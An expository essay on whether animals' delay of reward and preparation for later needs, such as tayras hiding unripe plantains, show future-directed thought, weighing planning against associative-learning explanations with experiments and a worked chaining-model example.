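# Waiting and planning for future reward as evidence that an animal thinks about the future

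## What waiting and planning are supposed to show

Many animals do things that benefit them only later. Some birds bury food and dig it up weeks afterwards, apes may keep a tool they have no use for yet, and the tayra, a Central and South American relative of the weasel, picks green fruit, hides it and eats it once it is ripe. Psychologists who compare the minds of different species have argued for decades over whether such behaviour shows that an animal thinks about the future. Philosophers are also interested, partly because some arguments about the harm of killing depend on whether the victim has wishes or plans for later.

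One can accept that an animal behaves this way and still doubt that it is thinking about the future. Soley and Alvarado-Díaz (2011), in *Prospective thinking in a mustelid?*, reported the tayra's habit and suggested that it might involve "highly developed learning abilities and/or prospective thinking", which leaves that question open.

In a simplified case, an animal finds a green fruit on Monday, leaves it alone, and eats it ripe on Friday. At least four things could explain why it left the fruit alone on Monday: an inborn routine, a learned policy, a belief or desire about a later time, or episodic foresight, which means imagining a particular event that may happen in one's own future. This list fairly closely follows the classification in *The evolution of foresight*, by the psychologists Suddendorf and Corballis (2007), which sorts ways of preparing for the future by the kind of memory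 behind them.

### Four explanations of the same behaviour

Natural selection can produce an animal that leaves green fruit alone, or hides it, without understanding what will result. A hibernator may hoard food before its first winter, so it cannot be relying on a memory of winter. *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays* (Clayton, Emery and Dickinson, 2006) gives two more examples. Solitary wasps stock their nests in a long sequence of acts, yet the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre found that a small change to the scene disrupted the whole sequence. Some German populations of black-capped warblers migrate southwest towards Africa and others west to Britain. When researchers bred birds from both populations in captivity, the young took the direction of their genetic parents wherever they had grown up. An animal with an inborn routine should perform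 it correctly the first time. It should also continue when the routine is no longer useful, and have trouble with a fruit that ripens in a way its ancestors never encountered.

A learned policy is a stored rule for what to do in each situation, which the animal applies without working out the consequences each time. Such rules come from associative learning, in which experience strengthens or weakens links between stimuli, actions and outcomes. In the simplest form, Pavlovian conditioning, a sound that regularly precedes food comes to trigger salivation by itself. An animal also becomes more likely to repeat an action in the same situation if a reward followed it before. According to Zentall (2010), in *Coding of stimuli by animals*, the early learning theorist Edward Thorndike thought that the reward strengthened the bond between situation and response but was not part of what the animal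 learned. An animal that has bitten into many sour green fruits and many sweet yellow ones might learn the rule "pass green, eat yellow", which doesn't refer to any future time.

The usual explanation of how a reward can strengthen an act performed days earlier is conditioned reinforcement, the process by which a stimulus that regularly precedes a reward becomes rewarding itself. Each step towards the ripe fruit can then reward the step before it (the equations of learning theory make this exact). An animal needs experience, usually a good deal of it, to learn a policy. It can extend the policy to things that look or smell like the ones it learned about, but it cannot change its behaviour at once when its goal changes. People also behave like this when they are absent-minded. Clayton and colleagues cite William James's story of a man who went up to his bedroom to change for dinner and found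 that he had put on his nightgown and got into bed.

A belief or desire about a later time would be something more. The animal would leave the fruit alone because it expects the fruit to be sweet later, or wants to eat it then. Outcome devaluation is an established test of whether an animal expects a particular result. The experimenter makes a reward less wanted, then tests, without giving any more of it, whether the behaviour that led to it drops at once. Clayton and colleagues describe how Adams and Dickinson ran this test in 1981. They trained rats to press a lever for either sugar pellets or pellets of mixed composition, and gave them the other kind when they were not pressing. Away from the lever, they then gave the rats an aversion to one of the two foods. Back at the lever, which now yielded nothing, the rats pressed least if the food they now disliked was the one that pressing had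 earned. Since no new experience with the lever had taught them to stop, they must have combined what they knew about what the lever produced with their new dislike of that food.

Clayton and Dickinson gave western scrub-jays, North American birds that hide food, a harder version. Each jay hid three peanuts in one side of each of two trays, then three dog kibbles in the other side of each. Three hours later, the experimenters let it dig up the peanuts from one tray and the kibbles from the other, so the first tray should have held only kibbles and the second only peanuts. They then fed the bird powdered kibble, which made kibbles less attractive. The bird had met peanuts six times in the first tray (three hidden, three recovered) and three times in the second. If the jays had relied on a simple link between tray and food, they should have searched the wrong tray, the first one. Instead, they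 searched mostly in the second, on the side where the peanuts should have been.

Both experiments are good evidence that an animal can expect a particular outcome, but that outcome is only seconds away. An animal that knows what it will find under the sand may not think about the days ahead. If it had beliefs about those days, it could change its behaviour as soon as a later reward lost its value, and it could use something learned in one setting to prepare for another. Relying on general knowledge would still limit it, since it might know that green fruit ripens without being able to recall any particular day when this happened.

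Episodic foresight adds the ability to imagine a particular event. Suddendorf and Corballis contrast knowing that the sun will set with picturing a sunset as the light gradually fades. As evidence from brain injury, they cite the amnesic patient K.C., who knew how to play chess and could tell stalagmites from stalactites but could not recall a single event in which he had learned these things. They also report that amnesic patients who cannot answer simple questions about yesterday are equally unable to say what might happen tomorrow. An animal with episodic foresight should be able to prepare for a one-off occasion after a single relevant experience, even when the kind of problem is unfamiliar. Because episodic foresight builds imagined scenes from remembered ones, it should fail when the animal has no memories of particular events to draw on.

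In the fruit case, though, an animal that merely believes the fruit will be ripe and an animal that pictures itself eating it will both come back on Friday. It is therefore much harder to tell belief from imagination by behaviour than to tell habit from belief. More than one explanation can also apply at once. Scrub-jays hide stones when they have no suitable food, so they very probably have an inborn urge to hide things, but learning or expectation may still govern what they hide and where.

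### The inference and its disputed premise

The argument from waiting or preparing to thoughts about the future has a simple form.

1. The animal gives up something now, or prepares something now.
2. Doing this pays only later.
3. The best explanation of what the animal does is a state in it that represents the later reward.
4. So the animal has future-directed mental states, that is, beliefs, desires, intentions or imagined scenes whose content concerns a later time.

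Careful observation has established the first two premises for many species. Premise 3 is the disputed one. Fabre's wasps satisfy premises 1 and 2, but hardly anyone wants to conclude that they think about the future.

Premise 3 requires that the animal's behaviour fit the future because the animal represents the future. Suddendorf and Corballis (1997), in *Mental Time Travel and the Evolution of the Human Mind*, borrow from the philosopher Fred Dretske the point that an event can change an animal, and the change can affect what the animal does much later, without carrying any information about the event. Something similar seems true of the future. Past rewards can leave an animal in a state that reliably leads to future rewards, although nothing in that state represents them. Supporting premise 3 therefore takes an observation that would have come out differently if the animal's behaviour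 did not depend on representing the future, such as the choice of tray in the jay experiment.

*Episodic Memory in Animals*, a philosophical review from 2024, calls the general difficulty the Problem of Alternatives, the problem of working out what else might explain the evidence and how to judge between competing explanations. Many psychologists have relied on Lloyd Morgan's canon, the rule that one should not credit an animal with a higher mental process where a lower one would do. The canon is a reasonable defence against wishful thinking, but it doesn't settle much here. A learned policy is the simpler explanation of one experiment, but it stops being simpler if each new experiment needs a new rule and a new training history. Even Suddendorf and Corballis, who are sceptical of animal foresight, thought that the distrust of animal intelligence might have gone too far.

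The conclusion in step 4 is also fairly modest. It would be true if the animal had a belief about Friday, even if it imagined no scene. Much of the literature concerns the more demanding claim that animals have episodic foresight, and the two claims are easy to confuse. If a critic shows that an ape need not have imagined an event, the ape may still have expected something.

Showing that an animal plans consciously would be a further step. In this field "planning" can mean model-based planning, which is choosing an action by using an internal model of the world to work out where it leads. Conscious planning is planning that the planner also experiences, as when a person feels herself looking ahead to tomorrow's interview. Endel Tulving, the psychologist who separated episodic memory (for events one has lived through) from semantic memory (for general facts), made this kind of experience part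 of his definition of episodic memory. He called it autonoetic, or self-knowing, consciousness, and Wheeler, Stuss and Tulving (1997) argue that it gives recollection its particular character. If one defines foresight in the same way, no behavioural test can establish it on its own, because a plan can explain an action whether or not the planner is aware of planning.

Researchers have mostly responded by testing for something less than conscious experience. People know when and where they were born without remembering it, so showing that a jay knows what it hid, where and when does not show that it relives the hiding. Clayton and Dickinson therefore called the jays' memory "episodic-like". In their 2007 article, Suddendorf and Corballis hope that brain measurements may one day stand in for reports of experience, but they note that scientists do not agree on what such measurements should look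 for, even in people. Concluding that an animal consciously looks forward to a future event therefore requires a further premise, supported by its own evidence.

### Needs the animal does not have yet

The modern dispute took shape around a 1997 article by Suddendorf and Corballis. They used "mental time travel" to mean recalling particular past events and imagining particular future ones, and claimed that only humans do it. Part of their argument was that the ability depends on a sense of oneself as lasting through time, an understanding that knowledge comes from experience, and the capacity to hold in mind a mental state that differs from one's present one. Children seem to acquire these together at around the age of four. Three-year-olds who find pencils in a sweet box, for example, do not understand that a moment ago they believed it held sweets. Suddendorf and Corballis found no good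 reason to think that any other species had all three.

The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is the claim that non-human animals cannot act for a need they do not currently have. If an animal cannot represent a state unlike its present one, then after eating it cannot understand that it will be hungry later. The hypothesis is named after Norbert Bischof, Doris Bischof-Köhler and Wolfgang Köhler, whose work on chimpanzees early in the twentieth century had persuaded him that they could solve problems by insight but lived within a narrow stretch of time. On this view, an animal can search for water, consult its memory and perhaps form a plan, but only once it is thirsty. A lion that has just eaten is no danger to nearby zebras, but a human who has just eaten may well be, because humans can anticipate being hungry again.

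The hypothesis is consistent with a surprising amount of foresight in animals. The chimpanzee Julia learned to choose between keys that opened boxes containing further keys, and could look up to five steps ahead to the box with food in it. Chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania trimmed sticks in one place to fish for termites in another that was out of sight. Under the hypothesis, both are examples of planning to satisfy a present appetite. In Bischof's words, "what is imagined is the resonance of current needs in a future environment".

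This gave experimenters a fairly exact requirement. An animal that has eaten its fill and still stores food because it will be hungry later would count against the hypothesis. Better evidence would be an animal that prepares for one need while a different need is stronger. A hungry animal that leaves a green fruit for later is consistent with the hypothesis, however long it waits. Suddendorf and Corballis admit that nobody had clearly defined "need" or "drive", so it is possible to argue after an experiment that the animal had some trace of the relevant appetite all along. Hibernators also store food against a hunger they do not feel. Defenders answer that hibernators do not anticipate anything, which is fair, but it means that a change of need is not enough to refute the hypothesis. Experimenters also have to rule out inborn routines and learned policies.

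In 1997 the hypothesis rested mostly on a lack of evidence against it, which was weak support because there had been so few experiments. Suddendorf had surveyed 73 primatologists, comparative psychologists and people working on ape language. Five sent in observations that they thought might contradict the hypothesis, but none was a clear case. The best published anecdote against it was probably that of Franje, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo, who gathered the straw from her cage on a November morning and carried it outside for a nest before she could have felt how cold it was. Experiments followed, but in *Mental time travel and the shaping of the human mind*, Suddendorf, Addis and Corballis (2009) still judged that none had established a capacity comparable to the human one. Corballis appears to have changed his view later, judging by the title of a 2013 article that *Mental travels and the cognitive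 basis of language* cites, "Mental time travel: A case for evolutionary continuity".

### The spoon test

Tulving also believed that mental time travel was uniquely human, and in 2005 he proposed a test that could prove him wrong. He took it from an Estonian children's story. A girl dreams that she is at a friend's birthday party where the guests are eating chocolate pudding, her favourite, but everyone has to bring a spoon and she has none. The next evening she goes to bed with a spoon in her hand. The spoon test is whether a subject obtains an object in one place that it will need later in another. *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* (Scarf, Smith and Stuart, 2014) quotes Tulving as accepting that an animal's success on an equivalent test would "force the rejection" of his view.

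The girl in the story has had one bad experience, and she acts on it in a different place, with no pudding or party in sight to prompt her. But she may well be longing for pudding when she picks up the spoon. The spoon test does not require a change of need, so an animal could pass it without providing evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. A well-fed animal that stored food where it stood would provide evidence relevant to the hypothesis, even though it had not taken a spoon test.

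Psychologists first worked out what counts as passing by testing children. In 2011, Suddendorf and colleagues taught three- and four-year-olds to open a box of stickers with a key of a particular shape, then showed them that the key no longer worked. After 15 minutes of games in another room, the children could choose one of four keys to take back. The correct key was chosen by 65% of the four-year-olds and 29% of the three-year-olds, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Forgetting may explain much of the difference. When Scarf and others ran a similar task with a buried treasure chest, three-year-olds did steadily worse as the delay increased from zero to 30 minutes. Atance and Sommerville found no difference between the ages once they had controlled for memory of the original problem.

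It is less clear whether the children who pass are imagining anything. In *Moving Beyond "Spoon" Tasks*, Atance, Ayson and Martin-Ordas (2023) warn that a child may pick the useful object through association. If she likes the key because it has gone together with stickers, she would take it whether or not she had thought about going back. She might also choose it simply because she knows that locked boxes need keys. Suddendorf and Corballis therefore ask for more than the story contains. They require that the problem not yet be present when the subject acts, and that the experimenter exclude chance, inborn dispositions, learned responses and general knowledge. They think the best evidence would come from new problems of different kinds.

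They later added that a test must consist of a single trial, because repetition gives an animal the chance to learn a rule. Apes in the published studies had between 14 and 17 trials each, and children had one. Scarf and colleagues reply that the demand is unrealistic, since nobody can tell an ape what is about to happen. They also argue that repetition should, if anything, weaken a simple association, because the tool brings no food when the ape picks it up. They would hold apes to the standard that psychologists apply to preschool children, and they think Tulving's claim fails by that standard. That seems fair as a comparison between species, but it is less useful for premise 3, because if four-year-olds can pass by association, an ape that does as well may be passing in the same way.

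## How a simple learner comes to wait for ripe fruit

A child may pick the right key only because keys and stickers have gone together before, and an animal may leave green fruit alone for a similar reason. Whether this is plausible depends on what associative learning can do. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016) argue in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* that it can do more than many researchers have thought. Those researchers considered it too weak to explain waiting, since an animal that repeats whatever brought a reward should take the small reward in front of it. With enough experience, the learner in Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda's model comes close to the best possible behaviour in many tasks, including some where it is best to wait, even though it cannot work out where its actions will lead.

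### Two stored values and a rule for choosing

The learner moves through a series of situations, or states, which it recognises by what it perceives. In each state (S) it picks one behaviour (B) and then enters the next state (S′). Every state has an inborn value, u. The taste of sweet food has a high u and pain has a negative one. States in which nothing happens usually have a u slightly below zero, because they take time and energy.

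The learner keeps two kinds of number in memory. The action value, v(S→B), is its running estimate of what it gains by doing B in state S. The stimulus value, w(S), is its estimate of the reward that follows state S, whatever it does there. After every step it adjusts both:

Δv(S→B) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here Δ means "the change in", and α is the learning rate. The bracket measures surprise, the difference between the value of the new state and the old estimate. With a learning rate of 0.2, each experience moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards the newly found value. The two equations can have different learning rates, but Lind (2018) uses the same one for both. That paper, *What can associative learning do for planning?*, restates the model and uses it to simulate two well-known planning experiments, one on apes and one on ravens.

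Without w, the equation for action values becomes a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of conditioning from 1972. A learner that follows this rule can learn only behaviour that is rewarded immediately. The stimulus value, w, adds conditioned reinforcement. If a dog often hears a click just before it gets food, the click acquires a positive w, which affects action values exactly as food does. Value can then pass back from each step to the one before it, as far as the start of a long sequence. Enquist and colleagues call this process chaining, a term they take from the behaviourist B. F. Skinner.

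The learner also needs a way to choose. It could always pick the behaviour with the highest action value, but then it would never find out whether it had underrated the others. The model therefore makes the choice a matter of probability:

Pr(B in S) = exp[β v(S→B)] / Σ exp[β v(S→B′)]

The sum runs over every behaviour B′ the learner could choose in that state. The exploration parameter, β, controls how strongly the values influence the choice. When β is zero, the learner picks at random, and when β is large, it nearly always picks the behaviour it currently rates highest. Despite the parameter's name, a higher β therefore means less exploration.

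### The fruit example in numbers

This example is invented for illustration, but its learning rate, exploration parameter and large reward match the ones Lind used. A learner finds a green fruit and can either bite it or wait. Biting the green fruit is worth 1. If the learner waits, it next sees the ripe fruit, which it always eats, and the taste is worth 6. Seeing a ripe fruit has no inborn value. The learning rate is 0.2, the exploration parameter is 1, all learned values start at 0, and taking an action does not reduce the reward.

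The first time the learner waits, ripe fruit still has a stimulus value of 0, so the value of waiting stays at 0. The learner then eats the fruit, and the stimulus value of ripe fruit rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The second time, waiting leads to a stimulus worth 1.2, so the value of waiting rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. Eating again raises the stimulus value to 2.16. The third time, the value of waiting rises to 0.24 + 0.2 × (2.16 − 0.24) = 0.624.

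| Times the learner has waited and eaten | Value of ripe fruit (w) | Value of waiting (v) | Chance of waiting at the next green fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 27% |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.24 | 32% |
| 3 | 2.928 | 0.624 | 41% |
| 4 | 3.542 | 1.085 | 52% |
| 10 | 5.356 | 3.745 | 94% |
| 20 | 5.931 | 5.585 | 99% |

The last column assumes that the learner has already bitten enough green fruit to have learned that a bite is worth 1. Both values tend to 6, so in the long run the learner waits with probability e⁶/(e⁶ + e¹), a little over 99%. If the learner has no stimulus values, waiting never gains any value, because the sight of ripe fruit is not a reward in itself. That learner waits with probability e⁰/(e⁰ + e¹), or about 27%, only because it sometimes tries things at random.

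Enquist and colleagues ran a similar simulation, with a small reward of 1, a larger one of 5 and a penalty of 0.2 for each unrewarded step. The learner was slow to learn to wait, because it had to complete the right sequence by chance before the step in between gained any value. Waiting eventually became its usual choice.

When the experienced learner in the fruit example meets a green fruit, it has in memory the number 6, attached to the act of waiting. That number doesn't represent sweetness, ripeness or Friday. Enquist and colleagues say that their learner has expectations, because it registers when a reward is larger or smaller than its estimate. They suggest that this could explain why some animals become aggressive when food they are used to fails to appear. But the learner expects only an amount, with no indication of what will come or when. This is well short of a belief that the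 fruit will be ripe later, so premises 1 and 2 of the argument from waiting are true of this learner, but premise 3 is false.

### How much experience this takes

The learner has to wait by accident before it can learn that waiting is worthwhile. In the example, it waits on about a quarter of its visits even when waiting seems worthless. If the exploration parameter were 5 instead of 1, it would wait on fewer than one visit in a hundred, and might take a very long time to discover the benefit. Enquist and colleagues think this could be one reason why many animals find it hard to postpone a reward. Natural selection can help by making some species more inclined to wait from the start. For example, holding still after sighting prey often helps a cheetah but seldom helps a toad.

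Long sequences are much harder to learn. If an animal has to perform a series of *l* actions, chooses each from *m* possibilities, and must start again after any mistake, it needs at least *m* to the power *l* attempts on average. For four actions and a repertoire of ten, that is 10,000 attempts. Anyone who explains such a sequence by associative learning therefore has to show that the animal could have had the necessary experience.

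The task becomes far easier if the animal sometimes starts close to the reward. Black rats can learn to strip pine cones for the seeds, but Aisner and Terkel found that naive rats failed even after three months unless they were given cones that were already partly open. Young rats raised by skilled mothers get this start by stealing half-stripped cones. Enquist and colleagues simulated a harder case, in which young chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea learn to crack nuts with stones. Five steps, with about 40 behaviours to choose from at each, give roughly 100 million possible sequences. The simulated chimpanzee could occasionally steal an open nut from its mother, and most of its mistakes did not force it to start over. It became proficient after about 1,500 attempts, or about four years at one attempt a day. Real chimpanzees at Bossou become proficient when they are three and a half to five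 years old.

An animal gets a similar start with fruit, since it is likely to have eaten plenty of ripe fruit that it found without waiting. Suppose the learner in the example has done this so often that ripe fruit already has a stimulus value of 6. The first time it waits, the value of waiting rises from 0 to 1.2, which is more than the value of a bite of green fruit. An observer who had not seen the earlier meals might conclude that the animal had understood the benefit of waiting after a single experience. Quick success is therefore weak evidence of foresight unless the observer knows what the animal has already learned about each part of the task.

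### Where a planner would do something else

Enquist and colleagues borrow from reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which researchers call this kind of learner model-free. A model-free learner stores how well each action has turned out, but not what the action leads to. A model-based learner learns which state follows which and how good each state is. An animal that has learned this can do model-based planning, which means working out the value of an action when it chooses.

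Both methods aim at the same quantity. The reward to expect after state S, written w*(S), has to satisfy what mathematicians call a Bellman equation:

w*(S) = Σ P(S,S′) × [u(S′) + w*(S′)]

P(S,S′) is the probability that S′ follows S. The value of what lies ahead is the value of the next state plus the value of everything after it, averaged over the states that might come next. A planner knows the probabilities and calculates this value from them. The model-free learner doesn't know them, but it adjusts its estimates a little each time one state follows another. States that follow often change the estimates more often, so after many adjustments the learner ends up close to the planner's figure. The two therefore behave alike as long as the world stays the same. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something and watch what the animal does before it has had time to relearn.

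Outcome devaluation changes the reward. Suppose an experimenter feeds ripe fruit to a planner and a model-free learner, away from any tree, and makes both ill until ripe fruit is worth nothing to either. At the next green fruit, the planner works out that waiting leads to something it no longer wants, so it takes the bite worth 1. The model-free learner still has a value of 6 stored for waiting, because it encountered no green fruit while it was being made ill, so it waits 99% of the time. If it then finds worthless ripe fruit each time it waits, the stored value falls to 4.8, then 3.84, and drops below 1 only after the ninth time.

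Experimenters withhold the reward during this test, because otherwise the learner could correct its values as it went along and start to look like a planner. Lind recommends the same precaution for studies of planning. A recent aversion is also better evidence than a full stomach. Lind points out that a motivational state such as hunger can be treated as an internal stimulus, so an animal may have learned long ago that a certain action is worth little when it is full.

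The rats that Adams and Dickinson trained to press a lever passed the outcome devaluation test. The plain model cannot reproduce that result, so it is too simple to explain even a rat's lever pressing. Lind writes that the model can generate goal-directed behaviour, which is true if the phrase means behaviour that reliably reaches a goal, but not in the stricter sense used in devaluation tests, where the animal has to act on what it knows about the particular outcome.

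A second kind of change leaves the ripe fruit as good as ever but makes it unlikely to be there. Suppose a rival starts stripping the tree as soon as the fruit ripens, and both animals see this happen once. If the planner concludes that the rival will usually get there first, it starts eating green fruit straight away. But waiting is still better if the fruit has more than a one in six chance of surviving, because ripe fruit is worth 6 and a bite of green fruit is worth 1. The model-free learner keeps waiting until it has found nine bare branches.

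An animal that has met rivals before may be able to pass this test without planning. *Social learning through associative processes* (Lind, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2019) extends the model to several stimuli at once by adding up their values. If waiting near a rival at other trees has always ended in a loss, the sight of a rival could have a value of −6 for waiting, which would cancel the +6 from the green fruit. The learner would then change its behaviour at once, just as a planner would. The test therefore needs a threat that the animal has never learned about in connection with food.

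The gap between Monday and Friday causes a different problem. In the example, the learner saw the ripe fruit immediately after it decided to wait. A real animal walks away, sleeps, eats other things and meets many sights and smells before it returns. The equations connect each state only with the next one, so waiting would take its value from the path leading away from the tree. That path looks the same whether or not the animal bit the fruit, so it adds the same value to both choices.

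An experiment that Patricia Cronin published in 1980 shows that a minute's delay without a distinctive cue can prevent learning. Pigeons could peck a red light, which led to food, or a green light, which did not. Either peck turned on a white light for 60 seconds before the pigeon got food or nothing. These pigeons never learned the difference, pecking red and green equally often. For another group, pecking red turned on a yellow light during the delay and pecking green turned on a blue one. These birds chose red about 95% of the time, because yellow had become a conditioned reinforcer.

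If the animal passed the tree every day, each stage of ripening would be a cue for the next, and these cues could link waiting to the ripe fruit. With three stages between green and ripe, waiting at the green fruit would first gain value on the fifth complete run. That gain would be less than 0.002, but the value would eventually climb towards 6. If the animal stays away until Friday, and nothing it meets in the meantime depends on what it did on Monday, the plain model gives it no way to learn to wait. A planner that knows green fruit ripens in a few days could still choose to wait.

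Even so, success across an empty gap would not rule out every associative explanation. Some animals have specialised memories for particular tasks. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, can hide 30,000 seeds in a season and remember for months where they are, yet it cannot remember the colour of a light for much more than a minute. Enquist and colleagues suggest that chaining could also work on these specialised memories. The animal would then need a lasting record of what it had done, but would not necessarily need to think about the future.

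### From "could have learned it" to "did learn it"

Enquist and colleagues write that merely observing an animal plan gives no information about the mechanism behind the plan. If they are right, behaviour that fits planning and learning equally well is no better evidence for learning than for planning. A simulation can support Lind's conclusion that one "cannot rule out" associative learning in the ape and raven experiments. Lind also claims that there is little support for the view that these animals used a special flexible mechanism, but that claim seems to require a reason to prefer learning when both explanations fit.

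The traditional reason is Lloyd Morgan's canon, which favours lower mental processes over higher ones. In practice, it has privileged associative explanations. According to Buckner's *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and ‘Mere Association’*, the standard method of comparative psychology treats a cognitive explanation as legitimate only after researchers have dealt with the associative ones.

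Philosophers have found the canon hard to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* reviews their objections, including that "higher" and "lower" have no settled meaning. In the fruit example, the model-free learner does less calculation than the planner but needs much more experience, and nobody has explained how to weigh one against the other. There are also several kinds of simplicity, which can favour different explanations of the same behaviour. The chaining model, for example, has only three equations, but Enquist and colleagues allow any of its parameters to vary with the animal's surroundings, its internal state or the behaviour in question. To reproduce the case of a raccoon that learned to put a token in a box for food and later refused to let go of the token, they gave "keep the token" a higher exploration parameter than every other action.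 That is a reasonable guess about raccoons, but a good fit to one experiment is weak evidence for a model with this much freedom.

Morgan may have been reasoning from evolution rather than simplicity. According to the philosophers Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, he thought that higher faculties evolve from lower ones and must therefore be rarer. The modern version is that associative learning is so widespread that we should expect to find it behind any clever behaviour. Irina Mikhalevich objects that this argument may be circular, because if researchers call behaviour associative whenever they are in doubt, associative learning will look widespread.

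The best evidence for associative learning seems less open to the charge of circularity. In *Simple minds*, Heyes (2012) cites a survey in which Euan Macphail credited a species with associative learning only if it showed distinctive signs of conditioning. One of these is blocking, in which an animal that already expects a shock after a light learns little about a noise added to the light. Macphail found evidence that met his standards in fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and later researchers have reported blocking in insects and molluscs. Because these results don't assume associative learning by default, they make it a serious candidate in almost any animal, although a species that has it may have other abilities.

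Heyes defends roughly this position. She criticises both "association-blindness", the failure to consider associative learning at all, and "simple-mindedness", the assumption that an associative explanation should be preferred whenever it fits. She illustrates the first with an experiment by Horner and colleagues in which six female chimpanzees could choose between two colours of token. One colour brought a piece of banana for the chooser alone, and the other brought a piece for her neighbour too. The chimpanzees favoured the generous colour when they had a neighbour and chose at random when they didn't. Horner and colleagues took this as evidence that chimpanzees are sensitive to the needs of others. But the banana came wrapped in noisy paper. The chooser always heard rustling just before she ate, so the sound could have become a conditioned reinforcer, and the generous token produced it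 twice. Heyes argues that this explanation has to be tested, for example by delivering the neighbour's food silently, but she does not claim that it is right.

Sara Shettleworth went somewhat further in a 2010 paper, defending what she called "killjoy" explanations, which account for apparently humanlike behaviour by simple mechanisms. The paper's opening, reproduced in Improbable Research's *Consternation about cleverness of humans & others* (2013), compares animal behaviour with evolution and insect societies, where simple processes produce complicated results. She argued that researchers studying insight, the understanding of other minds and mental time travel had in each case credited animals with more than the evidence required. She also thought simple and unconscious processes explain more of human behaviour than we like to admit.

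Buckner takes a similar view of people and uses it against the critics. He coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging animals by an exaggerated picture of human thought. People who leave green tomatoes on the plant rarely picture themselves eating a salad on Friday. Most probably do it out of habit, or because they know in a general way that tomatoes ripen. If a critic says that a tayra isn't really thinking ahead because it imagines no particular meal, the same test would exclude much of what people ordinarily call planning. This is a good objection to an unfair comparison, but as with the children in the spoon tests, it doesn't strengthen the evidence about the animal, since people may often act without thinking about the future.

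Some critics of associative explanations argue from the evidence instead. Macphail held that associative learning is enough to explain all intelligent behaviour in vertebrates other than humans. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, reply with several findings about birds. Newly hatched chicks that have had no chance to learn about screens can work out which of two screens could be hiding an object. African grey parrots passed tokens to a neighbour who could exchange them for food, and did so less often when the neighbour could not exchange them. Most of the parrots did this on the first trial, whereas a habit learned during the experiment should have developed gradually. The chick finding does seem to show that associative learning can't explain everything, but the chicks could be using an inborn ability unrelated to planning. The parrot finding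 is more relevant, though we would need to know what the parrots had learned about tokens and neighbours before the experiment.

It may also be a mistake to treat "associative" and "cognitive" as opposites. The rats in the devaluation experiment had learned that the lever produced a certain food. That could be called an association between an action and its outcome, but the rats could still use it to decide against pressing. It is clearer to ask whether an animal has a record of what its actions lead to than whether its behaviour is "merely associative", and experiments can answer the first question.

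Mistakes are often the best evidence of the mechanism behind a behaviour because, as Enquist and colleagues point out, there is usually one way to behave optimally and many ways to go wrong. In Cronin's third group of pigeons, pecking red produced a yellow light, then a blue one, then food, while pecking green produced blue, then yellow, then nothing. Blue was the last thing the birds saw before eating, so it became a conditioned reinforcer. They pecked green about 90% of the time because doing so turned on the blue light at once, although it never brought them food. An animal that planned ahead and knew where each peck led would not do this. Conditioned reinforcement explains the behaviour easily, provided that the pigeons could not tell an early blue light from a late one, so there is good reason to think that learning produced it in this case.

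Evidence of planning would have to be just as specific. Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued in 1990 that identifying the mental state behind an action requires knowing what the animal would have done in different circumstances. To show planning, an animal that leaves green fruit to ripen would have to stop waiting at the very next green fruit it found after ripe fruit somewhere else had made it ill. If it kept waiting, it would most likely be following a habit that had been rewarded in the past.

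## Wild animals and ripening fruit

Field researchers mostly have to observe what wild animals already do and look for details that a simpler mechanism would not produce. Fruit suits this work because it ripens on a schedule that researchers can check, and an animal that comes at the wrong time finds either hard, sour fruit or a bare branch. Nobody seems to have tested whether a wild animal made ill by ripe fruit stops waiting for green fruit to ripen.

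### Tayras and green plantains

The tayra study began in 2004, when Fernando Soley was an undergraduate studying poison dart frogs at La Selva Biological Station in Costa Rica. He saw a tayra climb four metres up a tree, go straight to a bromeliad growing on it, and come down with a ripe plantain. The tree stood in a forestry plantation, where the rows look so alike that people easily get lost. According to *Do Tayras Plan for the Future?* (2011), a news report on the research, Soley thought the tayra could not have found the fruit by chance and must have put it there itself.

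A few years later he went back with Isaías Alvarado-Díaz, a self-taught biologist who lived nearby. They used motion-sensitive cameras to watch plantain plants. Toucans, coatis and opossums fed on ripe plantains on the plant, but only tayras snapped off whole ones, including green ones. The two men then taped radio transmitters into unripe plantains and learned that the tayras carried the fruit away and ate it later.

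Most animals that store food store a surplus they could eat right away, as squirrels do with nuts, but tayras pick and hide fruit they cannot eat until it ripens. Soley and Alvarado-Díaz describe this as the first report of a non-human animal harvesting unripe fruit. They suggest that picking early lets a tayra get its share before the many animals that eat ripe fruit start competing for it.

Fruit picked early must already be mature, meaning fully developed although still hard and green. Plantains and sapotes, the other fruit that tayras hide, are climacteric, so they can go on ripening after they leave the plant if they are mature when picked. A tayra that picked them too young would probably never be able to eat them. Soley and Alvarado-Díaz report that tayras accurately choose mature fruit, so they don't just take whatever is within reach. But a tayra could do this by following a rule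 such as "take the big green ones" without knowing why the small ones are no good.

The choice of fruits is better evidence, at least against a fixed routine. Sapotes are native to the region, so natural selection has had plenty of time to produce tayras that hide them. People brought plantains to the Americas only about five hundred years ago. The two fruits also look different and develop over different periods, so an inborn routine tuned to sapotes would be unlikely to work on plantains. A looser routine might work, though. If tayras have an inborn urge to hide large, firm fruit, they could have hidden the first plantains they found and then learned from the results.

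It is unclear whether learning alone could explain why tayras store unripe plantains and return for them later. The plain learning model could not explain a return after several days without visits, but it could explain one if the tayra visited the ripening plantain every day. It would therefore be useful to know how often tayras check on their stores.

Knowing how young tayras acquire the habit would be even more useful, but nobody appears to have followed them closely enough to find out. If a young tayra hid green fruit before it had ever eaten a hidden fruit that had ripened, the urge to hide fruit would most likely be inborn. If it began by stealing ripe plantains from its mother's hiding places, it would be learning the way young black rats learn to strip pine cones. The most interesting case would be a tayra that saw an unfamiliar kind of fruit ripen once and then started hiding green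 fruit of that kind.

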